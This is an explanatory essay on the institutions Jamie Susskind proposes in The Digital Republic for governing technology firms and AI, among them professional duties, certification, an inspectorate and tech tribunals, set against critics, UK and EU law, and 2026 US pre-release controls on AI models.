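# Jamie Susskind's proposed institutions for governing technology firms and AI in The Digital Republic

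## The problem the institutions are meant to solve

*The Digital Republic: On Freedom and Democracy in the 21st Century* is a 2022 book by the British barrister Jamie Susskind about how democracies should govern digital technology. It has 39 short chapters in ten parts. In the first five parts, Susskind describes the power that technology firms hold and explains why existing law does little to restrain it. In the other five, which contain 22 chapters, he sets out his principles and proposes professional duties for people in the industry, certification, a public inspectorate, tribunals for challenging algorithmic decisions, a broader competition law and panels of ordinary citizens. Joshua Huminski, in Diplomatic Courier's *Federalist Papers for a Digital World* (2022), likened the chapters to well-thought-out Twitter threads. The chapter proposing the inspectorate is four pages long and leaves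 a lot of institutional detail for others to fill in.

Susskind studied history and politics at Oxford, became a barrister in 2013 and has held fellowships at Harvard and Cambridge. An earlier book, *Future Politics* (2018), covered technology and political ideas more generally. According to *Jamie Susskind*, his profile on the website of his London chambers, 11KBW, he works mostly on commercial and employment disputes but has also acted for two of the regulators whose work resembles that of the institutions he proposes. He appeared for the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, in its litigation with the facial recognition company Clearview AI, and advised the communications regulator Ofcom during its investigation of an online suicide forum.

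The "republic" of the title refers to a tradition of political thought, going back to ancient Rome, in which the main purpose of law is to reduce unaccountable power. It doesn't refer to the US Republican Party or to abolishing the British monarchy. Unaccountable power, or domination, is the ability to affect other people's lives without having to answer to them, even if the holder uses it kindly. Susskind argues that law should reduce the unaccountable power that people hold over and through digital technology, a position he calls digital republicanism.

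In an April 2023 interview for Democracy Paradox, *Jamie Susskind Explains How to Use Republican Ideals to Govern Technology*, Susskind said the problem was "not Zuckerberg or Musk, but the idea of a Zuckerberg or Musk". Mark Zuckerberg controls Facebook, and Elon Musk was buying Twitter in the year the book came out. A republican objects to an owner having such power whether or not Musk would run Twitter well, which was the question most people asked. A wiser owner would have the same power and could sell the company to a foolish one.

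### From code to unfreedom

Susskind's argument starts from the fact that every digital technology contains rules about what people may do with it, which they usually cannot break. Someone who kept a library book too long used to pay a fine, but a rented film now disappears from the device when the rental ends. A driver rushing to hospital can speed and accept the penalty later, but a self-driving car might be programmed never to exceed the limit. Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, Twitter made it impossible for users to post a link to a *New York Post* article about Hunter Biden. Susskind borrows the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's comparison of ordinary law to a door with a "Do Not Enter" sign and code to a locked door.

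Code can enforce a rule by making it impossible to break. David Wineberg, in a reader's review of *The Digital Republic* on Goodreads, notes Susskind's fondness for human "naughtiness", small evasions such as skipping a fare or staying on for a second film. Law leaves room for these, and for the more serious case in which breaking the rule is the right thing to do. Code also differs from law in how it is made. Legislators make law in public, by a recognised procedure, and publish the result. Firms write code in private and for profit, and they can vary its rules from one person to the next.

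People's ability to refuse a technology firm's rules is a matter of degree. They have some freedom to walk away from the film rental, but less from a platform such as Twitter when much of a country's political argument takes place there. They have almost none when a lender or an employer has chosen the software, since a person who applies for a mortgage does not pick the algorithm that scores the application. The claim that people cannot refuse the rules is therefore strongest for the algorithmic decisions that Susskind's tribunals would hear.

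If code sets rules that people must follow, whoever writes the code has power over them. Susskind says software engineers are becoming social engineers, whether they know it or not. The industry usually defends itself by claiming to be neutral. In Digital Trends' *The world needs a better way to regulate Big Tech's unchecked power*, he answers with the example of Google's old autofill feature, which completed questions about Jews with antisemitic suggestions. Google said the feature only reflected what other people had searched for. Susskind accepts that nobody at Google intended the result, but he thinks this makes no difference, because leaving the suggestions in place was also a choice and it harmed people.

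The main philosophical step in the argument is from power to unfreedom. Republicans hold that people who depend on the goodwill of a platform's owner are unfree, even while that goodwill lasts. On a more familiar view of liberty, by contrast, a person is free so long as nobody interferes, so a platform that could silence its users but never does has taken no freedom from them. Republicans regard a slave with a gentle master as still a slave, and for the same reason they wanted an end to kingship rather than nicer kings, and employment rights rather than kinder bosses.

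Facebook's Oversight Board is a good test because the firm has accepted some restraint. The board is a partly independent body that reviews the company's decisions about content and has sometimes overturned them. In a 2022 Bristol Ideas interview, *Jamie Susskind In conversation with Andrew Kelly*, Susskind called it a positive step in one way but found it inadequate because it exists only by the choice of Zuckerberg and his colleagues. Other companies chose not to have one. His objection holds even if the board decides well, which might satisfy someone who cares only about outcomes. The same reasoning rules out most of what the industry offers as ethics.

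He gives a more concrete example in Mishcon de Reya's *In conversation with Jamie Susskind* (2022). Before the 2020 election, presidential candidate Joe Biden started a petition asking Facebook to limit harmful misinformation, and House Speaker Nancy Pelosi appealed to Facebook's advertisers to put pressure on the company. Two of the most powerful politicians in the United States could only ask, which can seem odd whether or not one thinks Facebook should have agreed.

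This conception of freedom comes largely from the philosopher Philip Pettit. In a review with the same title as the book, the sociologist Su-ming Khoo (2023) criticizes its foundations, arguing that elites have often used republican ideals to disguise their hoarding of power, and that the theory appeals mainly to people who imagine oppression without having experienced it. Khoo also doubts that one can separate the idea of a Zuckerberg from the man when inequality is so great that a few individuals are themselves the structure. By a 2019 Oxfam estimate, 26 people owned as much as the poorer half of humanity.

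The historical objection counts more against the republican tradition's record than against Susskind's use of it, because a principle that slave-owning republics betrayed may still be sound. The objection about wealth is harder to answer, because Susskind's institutions deal with power exercised through technology and would leave much of the power that comes from wealth intact. Even if every proposal in the book became law, a platform's owner would have to answer for the platform but would keep a fortune that can buy newspapers, fund campaigns and pay for lobbyists.

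The last step in Susskind's argument is that law must make this power answerable. When Digital Trends asked what steps people could take for themselves, he replied, "Very few, I'm afraid." He doesn't trust firms to do it either, because they owe duties to their shareholders and in a competitive market will do as little as their commercial aims require. As he pointed out to Democracy Paradox, the law already imposes duties in comparable relationships. A doctor owes a patient a duty of care whether or not they have a contract, and parents owe duties to children who never signed anything. In each case the law places the obligation on the stronger party because that party is stronger. Depending on the case, making power answerable may mean exposing a process to scrutiny, giving people a way to appeal, placing duties on those in charge, or breaking the power up. Susskind's proposals include some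 of each.

### Market individualism and the consent trap

In Susskind's account, technology firms escaped this treatment because of an outlook he calls market individualism, which leaves technology to private firms, consumer choice and individual consent. Its adherents assume that society works best when individuals pursue their own interests, and that the state should protect property and contracts and otherwise keep out. They expect countries to compete by lowering taxes and regulatory burdens. They also accept social media working as a market for attention, in which a popular falsehood beats an unpopular truth. Susskind told Bristol Ideas that market thinking is often fine, but he objects that it is still applied to technologies that now play a democratic role.

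Susskind argues that tech firms' use of personal data harms privacy, liberty and democracy, and that these losses fall on society as a whole. He thinks critics misdiagnose the problem when they complain, as they often have, that firms grow rich on people's data and pay them nothing for it. One person's data is worth little money, and in exchange the person gets Google and Facebook free, so in economic terms the bargain is quite a good one. Paying people for their data would not repair the losses to society.

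He also argues that technology is already subject to plenty of law and is not a lawless Wild West, so he titles one chapter "The Mild West". Some of that law strengthens the firms. His American example is Section 230, which gives platforms wide immunity over what their users post and how they moderate it. His main example, in Europe as much as in America, is law that relies on consent.

Susskind calls the problem the consent trap. The law treats a click on "I agree" as a person's protection against a technology firm, but the click protects nobody. Hardly anyone reads the terms, and most who do fail to understand them. Even those who understand them find phrases such as "we may share your data with third parties", which could mean almost anything. According to Khoo, Susskind writes that meaningful consent would be impossible even if every consumer were a trained lawyer with a passion for dull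 documents.

There are two serious reasons behind this apparent joke. The first is that users lack bargaining power. They cannot strike out a clause, and as the Australian barrister Sean O'Brien notes in a review also called *The Digital Republic*, there is often no practicable alternative to the service. The second would apply even if users could negotiate. In a passage that Wineberg quotes, Susskind points out that people cannot know what their data will reveal once a firm combines it with other data, including data about other people. So even the lawyer with the passion for documents would be agreeing to something unknown, partly on behalf of strangers.

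Consent is a trap as well as a useless ritual, because the click has legal effect. The user is treated as having accepted terms the firm wrote, so a rule that should have corrected an imbalance of power confirms it. Consent does sometimes protect people, as when a person refuses to let an app see her location. But the objection holds against consent as the first line of defence, the role many legal systems give it, and it explains why Susskind wants obligations that bind a firm whatever its users have clicked.

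### Four principles

Susskind sets out four principles for the law that would replace this. Andrew Kelly listed them when he interviewed Susskind for Bristol Ideas, and Susskind expanded on the last two.

The preservation principle is that no institution for governing technology is acceptable if it leaves the state unable to function as a democracy.

Under Susskind's domination principle, law should reduce the unaccountable power of digital technology. An institution meets this standard only if someone outside the firm can compel it to account for its conduct. Meta's Oversight Board does not meet it, however good its decisions, because Meta set the board up voluntarily.

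The democracy principle requires that the design and development of powerful technologies reflect, as far as possible, the moral and civic values of the people who live under them. It therefore rules out letting regulators, however able, invent the standards they enforce on firms. Susskind wants citizens' panels as well as inspectors so that these values come from the public.

Parsimony means restraint in what the state itself may do. Susskind told Bristol Ideas that the last thing he wanted was a reform that merely moved unaccountable power from corporations to governments. A new public body should therefore have only the power its task needs, and should itself be accountable. On social media, for example, he would require platforms to have adequate systems for meeting aims that a parliament sets, but would keep the government out of decisions about particular posts.

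Khoo finds Susskind "oddly ambivalent" about the state. This ambivalence comes from parsimony, and it is probably unavoidable for a republican, who has to fear both the state and the companies. But it makes the institutions hard to design. An inspectorate strong enough to examine a very large company's systems would itself hold considerable power, while one too weak to worry anybody might be blocked by the company's lawyers.

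### Which countries, and whose rules

The programme applies only to democracies with the rule of law, and Susskind says he is not writing about China or Russia. In practice the range is narrower still. Library Journal's short notice of the book describes its subject as how people in the European Union and the United States might govern digital technology.

Within that range he wants national rules before global ones because of the democracy principle. France and the United States both protect free expression, but Holocaust denial is a crime in France and lawful in the United States. Susskind sees no reason why a French user of a social network should live under American speech norms, or an American under the decisions of European judges. He also thinks a global agreement is very unlikely. In a talk at Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, he said he did not expect China and the United States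 to agree on rules for social media in our lifetime, and that waiting for them would leave the industry under-governed. He added that a cynic might suspect large firms of calling for global rules because they know none will come. Firms already adapt to local law, so a swastika posted on Twitter may be visible in the United States but hidden in Germany.

Susskind argues that large markets lead firms based elsewhere to follow stricter rules. German car manufacturers changed their products to sell in California after the state set emission standards, and companies far outside Europe began to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, after the EU adopted it. This is his answer to the standard worry that national rules will drive firms to laxer countries, which he calls the Delaware effect, after the American state whose company law has attracted so many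 corporations.

Both examples support his claim that a firm will accept strict rules to keep a rich market, but they don't show that the rules were good. GDPR treats consent as one of the lawful grounds for using personal data, so the consent trap has spread with it. The answer also works much better for the EU or the United States than for a country of five million people, which cannot count on any firm to redesign a product for it. Such a country will often end up with standards written in Brussels or California. That may well be better than no standards, but its citizens would be living under other people's values, which is what Susskind objected to on behalf of the French.

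Susskind told Democracy Paradox that he was offering a "menu" of solutions, since the law that suits social media may not suit robotics. Kelly notes that the book disclaims being a blueprint and admits that real change will be fiendishly hard, although Simon & Schuster's page for the American edition advertises "a plan for the digital age". A legislature could set up the tribunals without the citizens' panels, but some proposals depend on others. For example, a legal duty to build fair algorithms achieves little if no public body has the power and expertise to examine them.

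## Duties, certification and inspection

Susskind often compares people in technology with pharmacists, and he wants digital systems to face some version of the four kinds of rule that govern a British pharmacy. Pharmacists must be on a professional register and can be removed for misconduct. The pharmacy must meet standards for operating safely, and inspectors can visit to check that it does. Medicines need a licence from a separate agency before they can be sold.

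The four devices apply to different people and carry different penalties, but reviewers tend to group them together. The *Irish Times* review of *The Digital Republic*, for example, lists certification, inspections, oversight, transparency and liability in a single sentence.

| Device | Who must comply | Test | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional duty | A person, because of her role | Did she act with integrity, and is she fit for the role? | A professional regulator | Fine, suspension or striking off |
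| Standard for systems | The firm | Are its systems adequate to reach a goal set in law? | A regulator, which has the last word | A penalty on the firm |
| Certification of a product | The maker | Does the product pass a test against a standard? | A certifying body | No certificate and, where the law requires one, no sale |
| Inspection | The firm, which must open its systems | Does the technology comply with the law? | The inspectorate | A penalty under whichever rule the firm has broken |

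Susskind is most specific about the sanctions on people. For firms, he told Bristol Ideas only that there are consequences for falling below a legally enforceable standard, so the last three rows list the penalties that such devices usually carry.

### Duties on people

Susskind contrasts software with medicine in a passage of the book quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *What Remains of Our Humanity in the Digital Republic*. He writes that software engineers and technology executives need no certificate or ethical qualification. The industry has no enforceable code of conduct and no duty "to put the public ahead of profit", and hardly anyone in it fears being struck off.

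Susskind, a barrister, finds it misleading when technology firms argue, as they sometimes do, that they should be allowed to regulate themselves because lawyers and doctors do. His regulator consists largely of lawyers, with some government oversight, so the profession regulates itself in that sense, but individual barristers do not. If Susskind breaches his code of conduct, the regulator can fine him or end his career without his consent. When a technology firm asks to regulate itself, it usually means that it will write its own rules and decide whether it has kept them. Susskind told Bristol Ideas that he would say "great" if the industry really wanted the system doctors and lawyers have.

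A licence also makes employees answerable to their profession as well as their employer. Santa Clara University's *New Practices Needed for Trustworthy AI* points out that doctors and accountants can lose their certification for failing their profession's standards, which gives them a commitment to the profession that can outweigh their commitment to an employer. An engineer whose manager tells her to skip a safety test now risks her job if she refuses. If she were licensed, she could tell the manager that she might lose her licence by agreeing.

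### A hiring algorithm with many authors

Suppose a company sells employers a system that ranks job applicants. One engineer assembles ten years of hiring records, another chooses what the model should predict, and a third trains it. A product manager decides how high an applicant must score to get an interview. Because the old records favoured men, the system ranks women below equally good men, though nobody intended it to.

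Susskind thinks bias often arises without malice. He told Mishcon de Reya about voice recognition systems that cannot recognise women's voices because they were trained on men's, a flaw he blames on rooms full of similar young men. A duty of integrity fits such cases poorly. In *Wingate v Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2018), the English Court of Appeal described integrity as adherence to the ethical standards of one's own profession. Solicitors have centuries of such standards, but software engineers have no enforceable ones, so the duty would have little content at first. It would cover an engineer who noticed that a system worked worse for women and hid it, but probably not one who never checked. For that the law needs a duty of competence, such as a duty to test for bias before release. Susskind may have meant to include this when he listed "professionalism" beside integrity and probity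 in his Democracy Paradox interview.

Susskind has not been consistent about who would owe the duty. He spoke to Democracy Paradox of "senior people" and to Digital Trends of "powerful individuals". He described a broader group to Bristol Ideas, first anyone who designs algorithms that decide on jobs, mortgages or insurance, and then people who work in the industry generally. Wineberg, in his review of *The Digital Republic*, takes him to want degrees and licences for engineers, user-experience designers, privacy staff and e-commerce professionals.

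Limiting the duty to executives fits Susskind's theory better, because he justifies duties by the power of the person who owes them, and an engineer who cleans data has very little power. But the people most likely to notice the problem would then owe no duty to anyone outside the firm.

British banking law suggests a solution. Since 2016 regulators have approved senior managers individually, and each manager answers for a named part of the bank. Most other staff owe a few basic duties, the first of which is to act with integrity. Susskind himself mentions finance as a model and borrows its phrase "fit and proper person". Under similar rules, the engineer who hid the gap would be in breach, but the one who cleaned the data in good faith would not. The executive in charge of the product would have to show that she took reasonable steps to have it tested. This seems the best reading of Susskind's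 proposal, though he hasn't spelled it out. It also addresses cases where many people each contribute a little to a harm and a regulator might otherwise find nobody to hold responsible.

Duties on individuals are harder to impose when their work is moderating speech. Adam Cohen writes in *Bringing the Internet under control* that Susskind proposes checklists of what moderators must do, with fines or disqualification for those who fail. Cohen likes much of the book but calls this a "political nonstarter" in the United States, and points to the collapse in 2022 of a Department of Homeland Security advisory board on disinformation. The legal obstacle has grown since he wrote, because in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to show in its main feed as expression protected by the First Amendment.

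Another objection follows from Susskind's own theory. Low-paid contractors do much of the moderation on large platforms, and disqualifying one of them would punish the person with the least power in the system. The proposal makes more sense if "moderator" means whoever runs the moderation system and the checklist covers procedure, such as giving reasons for a removal. Even then, a hostile politician could describe it as the government disciplining people over speech.

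### Goals in law, methods left to the firm

Susskind wants standards as well as individual rights because, he argues, many digital harms leave no individual with a loss to sue over. A woman rejected by a hiring system has been harmed individually and could in principle sue. But if several platforms together make public debate worse, no single citizen has lost anything that a court could put a price on. A standard applies to an industry, a product or a group of people, and a regulator can enforce it without waiting for a victim to come forward.

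Standards can prescribe methods or only results. For social media, Susskind prefers to prescribe results. He gives the example of a rule requiring a platform to have "adequate systems" for removing misinformation about vaccines. The platform would choose its own staff and software, since it knows more about them than any official, and the regulator would decide whether the systems were adequate. Susskind admits that the test is vague, but says that law is full of vague tests whose meaning becomes clearer over time.

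Under Susskind's standard, a platform would not be in breach merely because one false post about a vaccine reached a million people. The regulator would examine how the platform looks for such posts, how fast it acts on reports and whether its recommendations spread them further. The state still could not stay entirely out of decisions about speech, because someone has to define misinformation before anyone can measure how well a system removes it, and official advice changes during a pandemic.

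In 2023 Susskind compared his plan to the British bill that became the Online Safety Act. Carnegie UK (2023), a charity that created the approach behind the bill, described it as a statutory duty of care focused on systems and processes and enforced by a regulator. The bill became law in October 2023. The regulator, Ofcom, began enforcing the duties on illegal content in March 2025 and those on protecting children that July. Platforms must assess the risks of their services and take proportionate measures against them. Ofcom can fine a firm up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act also includes a limited version of Susskind's duty on senior people. A manager whom the firm has named to Ofcom can commit a crime by failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the firm answers Ofcom's demands for information.

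The Act differs from his plan in two important ways. The first concerns his own example, false claims about vaccines. Before the bill passed, ministers dropped the proposed duties on content that is legal but harmful to adults. Most false claims about vaccines are legal, so a platform can carry them to adults without breaching the Act, unless a post amounts to an offence, such as knowingly sending a false message to cause harm.

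The other difference is in how freely firms can choose their methods. Ofcom publishes codes of practice that recommend specific measures, and the law treats a firm that adopts them as compliant. A firm may do something else, but it must be able to show that its alternative works. Most lawyers would advise a client to follow the code, so for many firms a law that set goals has become close to a list of methods. Small firms may well prefer this, because following a list costs less than arguing about what "adequate" means.

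### Certificates and inspectors

Certification assesses a product, not the character of the people who made it. Susskind uses the word for two arrangements. The first is a label that informs customers, who can then go elsewhere. He told Bristol Ideas that he would rather eat in a restaurant with a food hygiene certificate than in one without. The second is a permission that the maker must have before selling the product. He told Democracy Paradox that "certain products" should go through testing and then licensing and approval.

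A label would do little good for the hiring system. The employer chooses the software, so the applicants whom the certificate protects can't refuse to buy an uncertified product. A responsible employer might insist on a label anyway, perhaps to avoid being sued. But to protect applicants from employers who don't care, the law has to require the certificate.

Susskind describes how a certifier could test such a system without understanding its inner workings. The certifier would count how many people of each racial group apply and how many succeed, and compare the results with test cases. The same method would work for sex. If the system gave interviews to 30 of every 100 men and 18 of every 100 equally qualified women, women would succeed at 60 percent of the men's rate, and the certifier could refuse to certify it. Someone would first have to decide how large a gap is too large. Susskind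 says a pass makes discrimination in a particular case "very unlikely", not impossible. A system that is fair on average can still treat an individual applicant badly, and such applicants would need somewhere to complain.

Cohen finds certification before sale promising, and compares it to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of drugs for the American market. He adds that the certifier might even judge whether a product fits a community's values. The comparison is imperfect because an approved drug stays the same molecule, while a firm may retrain its hiring model every month. A new employer may also use the model on a very different pool of applicants. A certificate could therefore be out of date within months. The certifier would have to test again after any important change, or an inspector would have to check what the firm is currently running.

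Susskind wants a public body that can investigate and oversee digital systems and test whether they comply with the law. Cohen likens its audits to inspections of industrial plants. A plant inspector can usually get in and see the machinery, but digital firms protect their code and data as trade secrets. Even an expert who gets access may be unable to explain why a machine-learning system reached a given result, and often the firm's own engineers can't either.

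The table of contents reproduced by Obálky knih, a Czech book database, places the inspectorate at the start of a part of the book called "Openness", which ends with a chapter on "A Duty of Openness". The two ideas belong together, because inspectors without a right of access could only request information. The law can deal with trade secrets fairly easily. A firm could show its code to officials under a duty of confidence, as companies already show their accounts to tax inspectors, without publishing it or revealing anything to rivals.

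No legal duty can make a complex model easy to explain, so the inspectorate would have to measure such a model's outcomes, as the certifier does. It could also examine records of where the training data came from, what tests the firm ran and who approved the release. In the hiring case, inspectors might well learn more from those records than from the code. A professional regulator would also need them as evidence against the executive in charge.

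### Compliance costs and captured regulators

In a review excerpted on Book Marks, the writer Ian Leslie doubts that Susskind gives enough weight to the costs of regulation. He argues that only big companies can afford enough compliance officers, so regulation may keep start-ups out and entrench the firms it was meant to restrain.

Susskind accepts that regulation can favour large companies over small ones. According to the *Irish Times* review, he criticises the existing rules on consent for this reason, since large companies satisfy them easily while small ones without large legal teams are penalised. He argues that better rules would produce better results. He told Bristol Ideas that a minimum standard can lead companies to compete to exceed it, perhaps by building a more transparent algorithm, and that people more readily use a product they trust. He also credits the GDPR with making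 business between countries easier by harmonising the rules on data.

These are decent arguments that regulation needn't stop innovation in general, but they barely address Leslie's point about who does the innovating. If testing a hiring system costs $500,000, a firm with billions in revenue will barely notice, while a company of ten people may give up. The remedy is to make the rules less demanding for less dangerous systems. Susskind moves in this direction when he asks that platforms' systems be "proportional" as well as adequate. This remedy works less well for certification, since a small company's hiring system can do as much harm to each applicant as a large company's. Public money for testing would help small companies get certified, though Susskind does not suggest it in his interviews.

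Charles Arthur, another reviewer, fears that the industry would capture its regulators, so that officials came to serve the firms they oversee. Susskind acknowledges this risk, and told Democracy Paradox that unless governments were better resourced and better informed, the result would be bad law, "subject to industry capture". He also conceded to Bristol Ideas that private firms often outmatch regulators in and out of court, and that public bodies struggle to keep good scientists because the big companies have more data and computing power.

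To help the law keep pace with technology, Susskind argues that governments should employ people to foresee problems and prepare answers, and that regulation should accompany a technology from the start. He calls this a fence at the top of the cliff instead of an ambulance at the bottom. He also favours flexible duties, because a duty to act with integrity applies equally to the use of new and old technologies.

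Both remedies address slowness more than capture. Anticipation requires experts whom regulators struggle to keep. A broad duty leaves more to the regulator's judgment, which helps if the regulator is independent but is dangerous if it isn't. Under the professional model, a body made up largely of technologists would know the subject well but might be slow to strike off former colleagues. Some government oversight, which Susskind notes in his own profession, would help, as would members from outside the industry.

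### Brakes, and early access to AI models

In April 2023 Democracy Paradox asked Susskind whether regulating AI properly meant putting the brakes on some of its current uses. "I don't want to do that," he said, because he was excited about the benefits. He saw the problem as under-resourced governments and ill-informed politicians. Shortly before, more than a thousand academics, technologists and others had signed an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on training certain AI systems, on the same day that the British government published a white paper proposing very light regulation. In his *Financial Times* article *We need a much more sophisticated debate about AI*, Susskind wrote that reasonable people held both views. He advised both sides against arguing from a single crisis, company or model, since rules built around one would soon be out of date.

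A year earlier he had left more room for a halt, telling Bristol Ideas that "just sometimes" the brakes might be necessary before someone unleashed an "earth-destroying technology". The two remarks are compatible, because the later one was about current applications and the earlier one about a catastrophe. His proposals would also delay some products, since any that needs a licence has to wait until it gets one. He rejects stopping a whole field when a regulator could stop a single product.

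In 2026 the United States began holding back individual AI models by a different method. An executive order in June proposed a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. A writer in Just Security observed that to impose licensing lawfully, the administration would have had to invoke an existing statute, which the order does not do, or get a new law from Congress.

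Events that month made the word "voluntary" hard to take seriously. The administration used export controls against Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and its public version Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the result as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable, and Anthropic withdrew both models until July 1. Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 only to a limited group of users whom the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this kind of access should not become "the long-term default". RANE also warned that such limits could slow American firms and help their Chinese rivals, a risk that Susskind's certification would also have to take into account.

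Critics with very different politics, including the Foundation for American Innovation in *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), concluded that the United States now licensed AI models in practice. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based" and said the government had not hired the experts it needed for the work.

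Susskind's form of certification would also let officials examine a product before its public release, but against a standard the maker could read in advance. Under a certification law, Anthropic would have known which tests Fable had to pass, and passing them would have entitled it to release the model. Axios' *AI+ Government* instead reported a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. A republican should find that troubling even if every decision was sensible, because the firms depended on the goodwill of officials much as users depend on that of a platform's owner. Susskind's parsimony principle is meant to prevent this dependence on officials.

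The American framework also differs in scope. It covers only the most advanced models and deals mainly with national security, so it would not apply to an ordinary hiring system that ranks women below men.

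## Challenging algorithmic decisions and limiting corporate power

In 2015 Facebook obtained a US patent whose uses include screening borrowers by their friends' credit ratings. A lender would average the ratings of an applicant's connections on a social network and reject the application if the average fell below a set minimum. Facebook is not publicly known to have used the method for lending. Susskind discussed it with Democracy Paradox because the statistics behind it may well be sound, since someone whose friends repay their debts is probably a slightly safer borrower.

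Susskind proposes tech tribunals to hear challenges to decisions made by digital systems. Suppose a bank's system refused a nurse a loan because several of her friends had missed payments, although she never had. Certifiers and inspectors would examine the system as a whole, whereas a tribunal could review her own case.

### Who could challenge what

According to O'Brien's review, *The Digital Republic*, Susskind wants an independent tribunal with specialist knowledge to hear disputes over "high stakes algorithms". Such an algorithm has a significant effect on people's lives, makes inherently moral or political judgements, and is used by a decision-maker with power over the person concerned. The bank's system qualifies because the loan may decide whether the nurse can buy a home, the bank has made the moral judgement that she should answer for her friends' debts, and it loses little by refusing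 her. A vending machine that charges more for a Diet Coke on hot days, another of Susskind's examples, would not qualify, since the buyer loses only a few pence.

Susskind discusses panels of ordinary citizens in chapter 20 and tech tribunals in chapter 23. A citizens' panel recommends an answer to a general question, such as whether lenders should use data from social networks at all, while a tribunal decides a particular dispute and needs members who can read a statistical report. The Irish Times conflates the two when it describes the tribunals as "citizen-based" and links them to Ireland's Citizens' Assembly.

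Susskind told Digital Trends that both individuals and regulators should be able to contest algorithms that distribute mortgages, jobs, housing or loans. He has said less in interviews about what a tribunal could order. If a bank refused a nurse a mortgage because of her friends' records, she would probably want it to decide again without them, and to compensate her if the refusal cost her a house. But an order confined to her case would leave the bank free to refuse the next applicant for the same reason.

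Individual appeals can even make a system less accurate. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who appeal against low grades that their children deserved, and win because human reviewers make mistakes too. Review should therefore cover the whole system's performance, including whether its designers built it to produce many errors. It is plausible that MiDAS, the software Michigan used to accuse people of unemployment fraud, was built that way.

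Susskind's next chapter is about collective enforcement, in which a regulator or a group acts for everyone a system affects. Britain makes group claims difficult. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the Supreme Court stopped a claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users over secret tracking because the claimant sought damages without proving the harm to each user.

The United States relies heavily on private lawsuits. Wineberg, in his Goodreads review of *The Digital Republic*, repeats Susskind's figure that private claimants brought 97 percent of the suits to enforce federal statutes between 2000 and 2010. Susskind thinks American politicians keep regulators weak because they fear what the other party would do with strong ones. Wineberg calls this untrue and blames decades of budget cuts. But the political scientist Sean Farhang, in *The Litigation State* (2010), found that Congress was more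 likely to encourage private lawsuits when it was in conflict with the president, which gives Susskind's explanation more support than Wineberg allows. Despite this reliance on private lawsuits, few lawyers would sue a bank over one small loan unless they could combine the nurse's claim with many others.

### When the firm cannot explain its own system

A bank that used only the patent's rule could explain a refusal in one sentence. It would have more difficulty if friends' ratings were one of thousands of inputs to a machine-learning model and it couldn't say how much they mattered. Susskind does not accept opacity as a defence. Under his rule, once a claimant credibly alleges that a system broke the law, the firm must show that the system complies. If it can't, he told Democracy Paradox, "the problem is with the system, not with the law".

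He presented this as a change to the usual procedure, in which the person alleging discrimination has to prove it. European law already shifts the burden of proof in some cases. In the *Danfoss* case (1989), women working for a Danish employer could not tell how it set their pay. The European Court of Justice ruled that if a woman showed that women earned less than men on average, across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that it was not discriminating. Britain's Equality Act 2010 also shifts the burden once the claimant has proved facts from which a court could infer discrimination.

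A lot therefore depends on what makes an allegation credible. If a refusal were enough, the bank would have to defend every refusal, but if the nurse had to produce approval rates by race, she would usually fail, because only the bank could work them out. Susskind's duty of openness might solve this problem if it made the bank disclose those rates before a hearing.

The bank might claim trade secrecy instead. The same European court addressed this argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), after a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result. A firm that claims trade secrecy must show the material to the court or regulator, which decides how much to disclose.

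Even if a bank can't explain why it refused one applicant, a tribunal could compare its approval rates across groups, as a certifier would. Suppose the nurse is black. Her case alone wouldn't show whether the bank refused her because of discrimination or an ordinary judgement about risk. But suppose the bank approves 55 percent of 10,000 black applicants and 70 percent of 10,000 white applicants with similar incomes and repayment records. In groups this large, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 1.4 percentage points only one time in twenty, so the system is almost certainly treating the groups differently. With only 20 applicants in each group, the same gap would be a difference of three approvals, which could easily be due to chance.

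The tribunal could find out why the nurse was refused a loan, which the figures would not show, by having the bank rerun her application with only her friends' records changed. If the model then approved the loan, the original records had caused the refusal. The bank could offer a certificate as evidence that its system is generally lawful, but this would not rebut that result.

### Acceptable algorithms

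Discrimination law could help the nurse if people in her town mostly have friends of their own race and black residents have lower credit ratings on average. The bank's rule would then appear neutral but put black applicants at a disadvantage. Under the Equality Act this is indirect discrimination unless the bank shows that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The bank would say it was avoiding bad loans, and the nurse would reply that it could have looked at her own repayments instead. Since January 2024, a white applicant who suffers the same disadvantage has also been able to sue.

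But this part of the law covers only unequal effects. The bank could give friends' ratings less weight until the racial gap closed, and still refuse some people because of their friends. If the rule burdened all the protected groups equally, nobody would have a claim. Susskind also cites an apparent finding that drivers with Hotmail addresses are twice as likely to crash, and says existing discrimination law does not cover an insurer that takes this into account. That may be slightly too strong, because although an email address is not a protected characteristic, age is, and Hotmail users are probably older than average.

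Susskind's chapter "Acceptable Algorithms" addresses this gap by adding a question, which he framed for Democracy Paradox as whether it is right or fair for access to a loan to depend on whether one's friends have repaid theirs. An accurate prediction doesn't settle that question. Under his democracy principle, the answer should reflect the values of the people who live under the system. The nurse could then win even if the bank approved every racial group at the same rate.

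Charles Arthur complains that Susskind leaves this test deliberately broad, but the breadth has a use. A lender might consult friends' records only to approve recent immigrants with no credit history, and many people who dislike the patent would accept that. A tribunal applying a broad test could allow that lending practice and still forbid what the bank did to the nurse.

If tribunals published their reasons and followed earlier decisions, they could make the test clearer over time, as Susskind expects to happen with his standard for social media. The first lender to lose a case would still be judged before the test became clear, though a tribunal could order it to stop the practice without fining it. A broad test also leaves specialists to decide what the public finds acceptable, which is hard to reconcile with the democracy principle.

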